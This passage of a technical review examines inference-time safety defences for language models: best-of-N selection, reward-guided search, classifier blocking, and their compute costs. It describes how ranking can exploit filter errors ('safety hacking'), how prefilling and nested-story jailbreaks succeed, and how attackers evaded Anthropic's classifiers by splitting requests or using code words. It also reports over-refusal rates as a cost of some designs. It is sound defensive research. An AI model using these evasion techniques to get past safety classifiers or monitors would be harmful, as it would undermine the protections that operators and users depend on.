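A filter's average accuracy says how many unsafe answers pass, but not how they will rank. Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a policy model that can write only two answers. The unsafe one has probability e, just passes the filter, and scores slightly higher for helpfulness than the safe one. The system returns it whenever it appears in the sample, which has probability

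1 − (1 − e)^N

Both scorers' average errors shrink with √e, so they can be arbitrarily small. But for any e above zero, a large enough N makes failure almost certain.

The failure rate depends on N in practice. If e is 0.0001, selecting from 20 samples fails 0.2 per cent of the time, and the failure rate reaches 95 per cent only at about 30,000 samples. A very accurate filter therefore gives good protection at ordinary sample sizes if it is equally accurate on the requests that matter, but an attacker can look for requests on which it is less accurate. If the tail condition holds for 5 per cent of requests, the overall failure rate rises to at least 5 per cent as N grows, however well the filter works on the rest.

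### From a toy case to 714 harmful prompts

Wachi and colleagues first simulated the problem in a toy case. In it, 39 per cent of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1 per cent are unsafe but pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60 per cent. The safe answers have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones that pass have 0.2, but the errors in the learned reward are five times as large for the unsafe ones.

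The share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3 per cent with one sample to 99.96 per cent with 8,192, while the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the answers that passed kept the unsafe share near its starting level, so the ranking caused the increase. When the researchers made the errors equally large for both groups, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 samples.

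The effect was much smaller in the experiment with a real language model. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote 256 answers to each of 714 harmful test prompts from three public benchmarks. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, passed only answers with a safety score of at least 0.95. Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter helpfulness model from the Safe RLHF project, ranked the answers that passed. A separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark then classified the chosen answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers repeated the ranking on the same answers with Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

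| Unsafe selections, when at least one answer passed | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 256 samples, total | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| – no safe answer had passed the filter | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| – an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. With one sample there is nothing to rank, so every failure means no safe answer passed the filter. With 256 samples this is rare, and most failures happen even though a safe answer was available. Both columns used the same filter, answers and judge's labels, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. Beaver gave more of its highest scores to unsafe answers than Skywork did.

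A likely reason is that Safe RLHF scores helpfulness separately from harm, so the ranking does not penalise a harmful answer that passes the filter. A ranking model that also penalises harm may therefore be safer, even though the filter is meant to remove harmful answers.

When Wachi and colleagues replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma, a 2-billion-parameter filter, and ranked with Beaver, the share of unsafe selections rose from 12.1 to 14.8 per cent. This is weaker evidence of an increase because the standard errors were 1.0 and 1.3 points.

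These percentages also leave out requests for which no answer passed and the system abstained. With ShieldGemma, abstentions fell from 14.2 to 1.3 per cent as N grew from 1 to 256. If abstentions count as safe, the share of all requests that ended in an unsafe answer rose from roughly 10 to 15 per cent. Extra samples turn some abstentions into answers, and a few of those are unsafe. An operator who wants the system to abstain on clearly dangerous requests shouldn't keep sampling until something passes.

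The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes. If it tends to flag detailed but harmless answers, and Beaver gives higher scores to detailed answers, some of the measured increase could be false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which scored the answers for safety and usefulness together, also gave lower scores to the answers Beaver selected as N grew. So false alarms are less likely to explain the whole increase, but human labels for the answers selected at N = 1 and N = 256 would be better evidence.

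### Limiting how strongly the ranking can favour one answer

To limit safety hacking, Wachi and colleagues adapt the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues. Their version, constrained pessimistic sampling, first applies the filter and caps extreme helpfulness scores. It then draws one of the remaining answers at random, giving an answer with score r a weight of

max( (r − λ)/β, 0 )

The program sets λ so that the average weight is 1, and the operator chooses β. Suppose three answers pass with scores of 1, 2 and 4. With β = 1, λ is 1.5 and the weights are 0, 0.5 and 2.5, so the system returns the top answer 83 per cent of the time. With β = 4, it does so 47 per cent of the time.

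Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter, and let D be the difference between the highest and lowest scores allowed. For the idealised version of the method, which knows the full distribution of answers, the guarantee is

|P(unsafe answer selected) − κ| ≤ √( (D/β) · κ(1 − κ) )

The limit on the unsafe rate doesn't depend on N, the number of samples drawn, so drawing more samples can't make failure certain. A similar limit applies when the method works from a finite sample.

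The bound is loose, however. In the toy case, κ is 0.025, D is 4 and β is 1, so the bound allows an unsafe rate of up to 34 per cent, but the measured rate stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent. The method also can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has admitted, because it has no other information to identify them.

With the Skywork reward model and 256 samples, constrained pessimistic sampling selected unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for taking the highest-scoring answer. Skywork's highest-scoring answers were more often safe, so sometimes drawing lower-scoring ones gave up part of that advantage. The guarantee limits how far the unsafe rate can move from κ in either direction, so it also limits improvement.

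Whether to use the method therefore depends on the reward model. An operator could test the reward model by labelling answers to some prompts as safe or unsafe and checking which kind gets more of the highest scores. If most of the top-scoring answers are unsafe, replacing the reward model might help more than limiting its influence. If most are safe, choosing the highest-scoring answer is reasonable at the sample sizes tested, but this may not hold for new jailbreaks or much larger samples.

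### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another form of pessimism lowers the scores of individual answers that the reward model may not understand. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the policy model. The prediction error tends to be larger on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of it:

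adjusted score = r − λ · (prediction error)²

Best-of-N then selects by the adjusted score. Scoring an answer costs about as much again as running the reward model.

They tested this on reasoning problems with Llama 3.2 3B and up to 512 samples, training the network only on school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Accuracy with 512 samples | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
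| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3 per cent at a smaller N before falling. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model's scores gave the best results.

Some of the penalty's benefit may come from recognising whether an answer has the required format. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty moves a wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the answer looked unusual because it lacked that format.

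Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but they didn't test this, and relying on familiarity is riskier there. After a strong jailbreak, the policy model usually gives harmful answers, so a network trained on those answers would penalise a refusal as unfamiliar. Training the network on answers to ordinary requests might avoid this, but a harmful answer written in the style of ordinary instructions could still look familiar.

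### What carries over to beam search and Saffron

The theorems on safety hacking assume that the system draws all N answers independently and then filters and ranks them once. They don't cover beam search or tree search, where earlier scores determine which text the policy model continues. Wachi and colleagues think such searches may amplify the filter's errors more, but their results don't show this.

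A simple calculation suggests that this worry is justified. Best-of-64 can make an answer at most 64 times as likely as it was under the policy model. A search that chooses the highest-scoring eligible token at each step has no such limit. If the search picked a token with a probability of 0.15 at each of 32 positions, the policy model alone would write that text less than once in 10²⁶ attempts, yet the search would return it every time. The reward model's average error on typical answers gives almost no information about its errors on text that rare. Limiting the choice to fairly probable tokens, as Saffron does, keeps each step plausible but doesn't keep the whole answer typical.

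Saffron also differs from the system that Wachi and colleagues studied because it has no separate filter and maximises the safety score itself. Its failures would be ordinary over-optimisation, as in the example at the start of this section. To be selected, an unsafe answer has to score higher for safety than any refusals, not just be more helpful than them. That should be harder when the candidates include clear refusals, which normally score well for safety. After a strong jailbreak, there may be no clear refusals among the candidates, and a harmful answer whose safety score is only moderately too high could be selected.

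Systematic errors are the most dangerous kind because a search can exploit them repeatedly. Pandit and colleagues warn that a cost model that reacts to keywords can miss harmful answers that avoid those words. A search guided by such a model's scores would steer towards that wording. Saffron bans tokens that never occurred in training, which removes one source of unreliable scores but does not fix a cost model's reliance on keywords.

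In Saffron's experiments, the attack success rate was still falling at a beam width of 64, with no turning point up to that width. This is reassuring only if the judge could detect the reward model's mistakes.

### When the selector and the judge share mistakes

If the same model selects and grades the answers, the grades will not reveal over-optimisation. In the opening example, a judge identical to the reward model would rate every overrated answer as safe, so the measured failure rate would be only 0.5^N for N samples. Increasing N from 16 to 256 would lower the measured rate from 0.002 per cent to almost zero, while the true rate would rise from 15 to 92 per cent.

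Using a judge related to the selector can produce a milder version of the same error. Suppose 10 per cent of the selected answers are unsafe. A judge that misses a tenth of them would report 9 per cent. A judge trained on similar data to the selector, or built from the same base model, might miss four fifths of them and report 2 per cent, because the unsafe answers that get past the selector are ones that related models tend to miss. The bias also makes heavier searches look better in comparisons, because they have more chances to find text that both models overrate.

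Wachi and colleagues could measure safety hacking only because they used different models to filter and judge the answers. If they had judged the answers with their filter, Llama Guard, at the same threshold, the rate would have been zero by definition. Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier they used as the judge aren't fully independent, because both are built on Meta's Llama models. The measured rate of 13.4 per cent may therefore exclude some unsafe answers that both models accept. It may also include safe answers that the classifier wrongly flagged.

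The same doubt applies to the results for InferenceGuard and LARA, and possibly to those for Saffron. All of these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer to write the answers, and larger models might write harmful text that is harder for a small guard model to recognise.

Researchers could measure the overlap by keeping the answers selected at several values of N and having the selector, a related guard model, an unrelated one and people grade each set. If the gap between the selector's grades and the human grades grows with N, the search is exploiting the selector's mistakes. If the gap between the related guard model's grades and the human grades also grows, that model isn't a suitable judge for the search.

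## What the search costs in deployment and what cheaper defences offer

Even where extra samples make answers safer, an operator has to pay for the compute to generate them. By the usual rule of roughly two operations per parameter per token, a policy model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 trillion operations to generate one 500-token answer, and about 128 trillion when N is 16.

| Work | TFLOP |
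|---|---|
| Writing one answer | 8 |
| Writing 16 answers | 128 |
| Scoring all 16 with a guard model of 1 billion parameters | 26 |
| Scoring all 16 with a PRM of 8 billion parameters | 128 |

The guard model processes about 800 tokens per answer, because its input also includes the request and its own instructions. Best-of-16 with the guard model therefore takes about 154 TFLOP, 19 times as much compute as a single answer. With the larger PRM, it takes 256 TFLOP, 32 times as much as a single answer.

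Saffron's reward model and prefix tree reduce the compute needed for scoring and shared text, but the policy model still has to generate the parts of the answers that differ. With a 70-billion-parameter policy model, generating the 16 answers would take 1,120 TFLOP, and the small guard model would add only 2 per cent.

### Memory, waiting time and harmless requests

The budget counts only arithmetic. Each unfinished answer also takes up memory, because the program stores keys and values for every token. For Llama 3 8B at the usual precision, this takes about 0.13 megabytes per token. Sixteen answers of 500 tokens therefore need about 1 gigabyte, on top of 16 gigabytes for the model. If the model reasons for 16,000 tokens before each answer, the 16 answers and their reasoning need about 34 gigabytes.

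In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) could fit 120 answers at a time on one Nvidia H100 graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. They point out that best-of-N hardly increases the waiting time if the hardware can generate all the answers in parallel. A card that serves a single user has spare capacity for the extra answers, but on a busy service they take up capacity that would otherwise go to other customers.

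With parallel sampling, the user also has to wait for the longest answer. If lengths are spread evenly between 100 and 900 tokens, the average answer has 500 tokens, but the longest of 16 has about 850. At 50 tokens per second, the user waits about 17 seconds before seeing anything, whereas an ordinary chatbot shows its first words almost at once. Best-of-N can't stream text this way because it can't select an answer until it has scored them all. Beam search can stream only the opening words that all its remaining candidates share.

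Most of this extra computation goes to harmless requests. If one request in 100 is harmful, best-of-16 generates 1,500 extra answers per 100 requests, and only 15 of them are for the harmful one.

### Stopping weak candidates early

The simplest way to save compute is to drop poor candidates before the policy model finishes them. Sun and colleagues start with far more answers than the GPU has memory to finish. Each time memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers and the program stops a fixed share of the lowest-scoring ones, such as the bottom half, until the remaining answers are complete. In one example, a request for help with theft, the opening of a refusal scored 2.92 and the opening of a compliant answer scored −1.88. The finished answers kept the same order, scoring 8.19 and −0.50.

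With one GPU, the method reached rewards for which best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs. That result applies to searches equivalent to thousands of samples, and to a reward for general quality rather than safety. The method starts rejecting answers only when memory runs short, which wouldn't happen with 16 answers of ordinary length. The gain was also smaller for the safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B, because its shorter answers gave the method fewer chances to reject any, and refusals are even shorter.

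An operator using best-of-16 could instead discard weaker answers at a fixed checkpoint. Suppose the policy model writes the first 100 tokens of each answer, the guard model keeps the best four, and the policy model finishes those. The policy model then writes 3,200 tokens in total instead of 8,000. Even with the extra round of scoring, total compute falls from 154 TFLOP to about 70.

The risk is that the checkpoint removes the best answer. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, estimate this risk with a simple model in which every token adds an independent random amount to the final score. The correlation between the score after τ tokens and the score after all L tokens is then

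√(τ / L)

In theory, a partial score must cover 64 per cent of the text to reach a correlation of 0.8 with the final score, but real scores did better. In beam search on mathematics problems, where the process reward model (PRM) scored the first part of each reasoning step, the correlation was above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. Early rejection cut total compute by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without lowering accuracy.

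Safety scores may be harder to predict from a partial answer. The simple model assumes that quality builds up evenly, but an answer can be harmless for several sentences and then give the dangerous detail in one. After a prefilling attack, the answers would all open identically, so scores at an early checkpoint would do even less to distinguish them. An operator would need to measure the correlation between partial and final scores on jailbroken answers before relying on it.

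### Sampling more only when it is needed

A fixed N wastes samples on easy requests. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) divides a shared sampling budget among a batch of requests. The policy model first writes a few trial answers to each request. The program uses their scores to estimate how much each request would gain from more samples, then gives the rest of the budget to those that would gain most.

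Their toy example is easy to adapt to safety. Suppose a model answers one request safely 95 per cent of the time and a harder one 5 per cent of the time, and the operator can draw 50 samples in total. If each request gets 25, the harder one has no safe answer 28 per cent of the time. If each gets ten first, and the remaining 30 go to the harder request when none of its ten is safe, that rate falls to 13 per cent.

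On real prompts, including some from PKU-SafeRLHF, the method was competitive with splitting a 20 per cent larger budget equally among the prompts. That saves about a sixth of the compute, which is small compared with a 19-fold increase. But the experiments used small batches with a large budget for each prompt, and a chatbot whose traffic is mostly harmless should be able to save much more.

The search could stop at the first acceptable answer. This requires a score with a meaningful cut-off, which reward models trained on comparisons lack. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) provides one by letting the people who compare answers reject all of them. The reward model learns to score this option at zero, so a positive score means that an answer is acceptable, not just better than the others. The system samples answers in small batches and stops when one passes.

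In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, this method made sampling over 22 per cent faster when tuned for speed. When tuned for reliability, it accepted 70 per cent fewer unacceptable answers. Nobody seems to have tested it on jailbreaks. For harmless requests, the first answer would nearly always pass, so the average computation would be close to that of one answer plus one check. Dangerous requests would take longer, because each failed batch means generating another.

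A system could also set N from the estimated risk of the request, before the model answers. If a screening model sends 5 per cent of requests to best-of-16 and the rest get a single answer, the average is 1.75 answers per request. No published study seems to have tested this rule, but a related system shows how it could fail. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attached a small classifier to the policy model's internal activations to sort requests into harmful, benign and uncertain. The classifier separated ordinary tasks from openly harmful requests well, but it often classified prefilling attacks as benign, and a risk-based rule would give those attacks a single answer.

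### Scoring from the model's own activations

A separate guard model has to process text that the policy model has already processed. A small network can instead take the policy model's activations as input, as InferenceGuard's critic does. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) describes a system that includes such a network and also makes ordinary answers faster.

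The speed comes from *speculative inference*. A small draft model writes the next segment of the answer, and the large target model checks it, which is faster than having the large model write it. In SafeSpec, the target model scores each segment for quality and rewrites it if the score is too low. A two-layer network called the safety head reads the target model's activations at the end of the segment and returns a safety score from 0 to 1. For Qwen3 32B, the head has about 13 million parameters, 0.04 per cent of the model's size. Qwen3Guard labelled the head's training data, so the head also learns Qwen3Guard's mistakes.

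If the safety score is below 0.4, the program removes the segment and inserts a reminder to check whether the text is harmful and to refuse if it is. The draft model then writes 20 alternatives, and the program keeps the one with the highest safety score, so SafeSpec in effect uses best-of-20 only to replace segments that score below 0.4.

Xu and colleagues tested it on Qwen3 32B with seven kinds of jailbreak, and measured over-refusal on XSTest.

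| System | Average ASR | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 1% |
| 20 alternatives without the reminder | 44% | 6% |
| One alternative with the reminder | 27% | 8% |
| SafeSpec: 20 alternatives with the reminder | 7% | 10% |
| Safety head with a fixed refusal | 1% | 73% |
| Separate guard model with a fixed refusal | 2% | 22% |

The reminder alone helped more than the 20 alternatives alone. It makes safe continuations more likely, and sampling then finds one. A search method that only selects among candidates, such as best-of-N or Saffron, might improve considerably with a similar instruction, which adds a few dozen tokens.

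On ordinary mathematics and science questions, SafeSpec was 2.06 times as fast as the target model alone. A similar draft-and-check system without the safety head was 2.14 times as fast, so the safety check reduced speed by only about 4 per cent. The alarm went off in about one ordinary request in 25. Under attack, it went off nearly four times per request, and the system ran at 0.87 times the target model's normal speed. This is a sensible way to distribute the slowdown, since the search doesn't slow most users' requests.

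These results matter more than most because they come from a larger model, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama gave similar ones. One of the seven jailbreaks did appear in the head's training data, applied to different requests, but the average for the other six is still only 8 per cent. The test also used existing attacks, whereas an attacker who knew about the head could look for text that it scores as safe.

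### Training the model to imitate the selection

An operator can also do the search's extra computation during training instead of for every query. *Distillation* in this sense means training the policy model so that a single answer follows the same distribution as the output of best-of-N. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) do this in *BOND* by minimising a measure of the difference between the two distributions. They tested the method on summarisation and on Google's Gemma models.

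For a service with many users, training the model on the chosen answers saves a lot of compute. Suppose the operator samples and scores 16 answers to each of 100,000 training prompts. At 154 TFLOP per prompt, that takes 15.4 million TFLOP, and training on the chosen answers takes perhaps another 2.4 million. Each later request uses 8 TFLOP instead of 154, so the operator saves as much compute as it used up front after about 120,000 requests.

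*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of distillation makes the policy model only as good as the original model was with best-of-N. For the jailbroken model that refuses once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 raised the refusal rate to 1.6 per cent at most. But the operator can repeat the process, starting from the improved model each time. A second perfect round would raise the rate to 23 per cent and a third to 98 per cent, because three rounds of best-of-16 amount to best-of-4,096. Sessa and colleagues use a similar repeated scheme.

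Repeating distillation also amplifies the reward model's errors, just as drawing 4,096 samples would, so the operator should test the distilled model with an independent judge after each round. A distilled model also takes longer to fix when someone finds a new jailbreak, because it needs retraining, whereas an operator who uses search can replace the reward model the same day.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* instead describes how to keep best-of-N and train the policy model to write candidates that suit it. The model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, adding more variety as N increases. This could make a small N more useful, but sampling the candidates still takes extra compute.

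### Other training that needs only one answer

Other kinds of fine-tuning besides distillation also compete with search. In LARA's comparison, Safe RLHF did better overall than best-of-20 while generating only one answer. Fang and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison with Saffron.

SafeThinker includes a copy of the policy model that Fang and colleagues fine-tuned with the method of Qi and colleagues, using 256 harmful instructions and examples of harmless requests. They tested it on Llama 3 8B and Harmful HEx-PHI with a ten-token prefill, as in Saffron's experiments. The attack succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time without a defence and 0.6 per cent against the fine-tuned copy. Against Saffron, it succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. The judges and answer lengths may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

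Against short prefills, a small amount of training appears to work far better than Saffron's search, with almost no extra computation per answer. But as the earlier tests of this kind of training found, it protects less well against very long prefills and makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Against a jailbreak that wraps the request in nested stories, the fine-tuned copy still failed 6.6 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the original model.

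Training can also teach a model to use extra compute only where it helps. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests, and the resulting models reasoned longer about the ambiguous ones. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to draft an answer and check it before replying. An adaptive version used about as many tokens as the original model on general questions, and achieved 96.4 per cent accuracy on XSTest's over-refusal test with Llama 3.1 8B.

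### Blocking with a classifier

The most common alternative to search is to generate one answer and block it if a classifier detects harm. A 1-billion-parameter guard model uses 1.6 TFLOP to process an 800-token exchange, which adds 20 per cent to the compute needed for an answer from an 8-billion-parameter model.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a large service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its first system, which has one classifier for the request and another that reads the answer as the model writes it. Both learn from synthetic examples based on a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, according to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An updated version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional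 Classifiers*. It increased compute by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past these classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or by having the model use code words in its answer. They replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they added a lighter classifier that screens exchanges first and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

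In the final system, the first classifier is a *linear probe*, which multiplies the policy model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. If the probe's score is high, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

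| System | Compute, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The evidence for the final system's lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for its greater robustness. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. A vulnerability is high-risk if the attack gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At the cascade's rate, testers would have found 1.7 on average in the same number of attempts, so the difference could easily be chance.

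Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1 per cent of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Best-of-16 with a small guard model adds about 1,800 per cent in the budget above. The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a month of the system monitoring traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the system's rules cover only a few kinds of weapons. A classifier for every kind of harm would have to learn a much less clear boundary and would probably refuse more requests.

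An operator can't reuse such a probe unchanged to guide a search. Cunningham and colleagues trained it so that it can give a low score to the harmless opening of an answer that later becomes harmful. That suits a system that stops text when it becomes harmful, but a search needs a probe trained on expected harm.

Blocking can also use less compute when it ends an answer early. In *MetaDefense* (2025), the policy model itself judges the request and then the partial answer. The number of tokens before the next check is proportional to the probability the model gives to "harmless", so a clearly innocent answer gets few checks. The checks reuse stored keys and values, and the system stops as soon as the request or partial answer fails one.

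### Repairing the reasoning

A system can also correct a single answer as the model reasons. *SFCoT* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores each reasoning step using a list of sensitive words, a small language model and a check against earlier steps. If the weighted average is high, the model continues, and if it is very low, *SFCoT* stops the answer. If it is in between, *SFCoT* writes several paraphrases of the step and scores them. Widely differing scores suggest that the wording disguises something, so *SFCoT* rewrites the step.

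On 195 jailbreak prompts with Qwen3 8B, this reduced ASR from 59 to 12 per cent, while a filter on the final answer reduced it only to 45 per cent. The filter was probably weak, since the guard model in the SafeSpec experiments reduced ASR from 65 to 2 per cent, although against different attacks. Rewriting steps gave about the same ASR as cutting the answer off (12.3 against 13.8 per cent, a difference of three prompts), but raised a judge's rating of answer quality from 2.1 to 4.6 out of 5.

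SFCoT also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks, from 77 to 70 per cent on general knowledge and from 90 to 83 per cent on school mathematics. Few operators would accept that for all their users, even if the method added little compute or delay, neither of which Pan and colleagues report.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, adjust the model's input instead. They slightly change the numbers that represent the request inside the model, generate answers, and keep adjusting in the direction that lowers the score from OpenAI's moderation service. This removed nearly every flagged answer for models of 1 to 20 billion parameters, usually within two steps, though the same service both guided the changes and judged the results. Each step needs several new answers, so the method doesn't clearly use less compute than best-of-N.

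### What search adds to blocking

A search can return a usable answer, such as general safety advice in place of dangerous instructions, whereas blocking gives the user only an error message or a stock refusal. Searching also reduces the harm from false alarms, because when a harmless request triggers one, the model tries again instead of refusing. This benefit is large with an inaccurate detector like SafeSpec's safety head, where resampling cut over-refusal from 73 to 10 per cent but let a few more attacks through.

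Search offers less benefit when the detector is accurate. If a classifier refuses one request in 2,000, search can improve at most that one. If the 8-billion-parameter service ran best-of-16 only on the 0.05 per cent of requests it blocked, search would add only about 1 per cent to total compute. Running it on the 5.5 per cent of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates would roughly double the total.

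This makes search more plausible as a fallback than as the normal way to answer. The operator should still exclude the most dangerous subjects from the search, because a refusal is good enough there and every new attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss a harmful answer.

### What companies have disclosed

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues listed building classifier signals into the sampling process as future work. The Anthropic system they describe therefore monitors and blocks answers but doesn't search for better ones. They describe OpenAI's safeguards for high-risk subjects as a quick topic filter followed by a classifier that uses more compute, which is also a blocking design. Either company could be using reward-guided sampling in other products, or could have introduced it since then, without announcing it, and users would have no easy way to tell.

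### Why search doesn't protect open weights

Search makes a service safer without changing the model itself. The reward model and the selection rule are separate from the policy model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the search and get the same answers as before, including the harmful ones. Publishing the reward model alongside the weights doesn't prevent this, because users can choose not to run it.

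External classifiers and SafeSpec's safety head have the same limit. Distillation and other fine-tuning do change the weights, so their effects remain when someone copies the model, but anyone with the weights can weaken or remove those effects through further training. Search can still protect people who use an open model through a company's servers, as long as customers can't switch the search off or see the rejected candidates.
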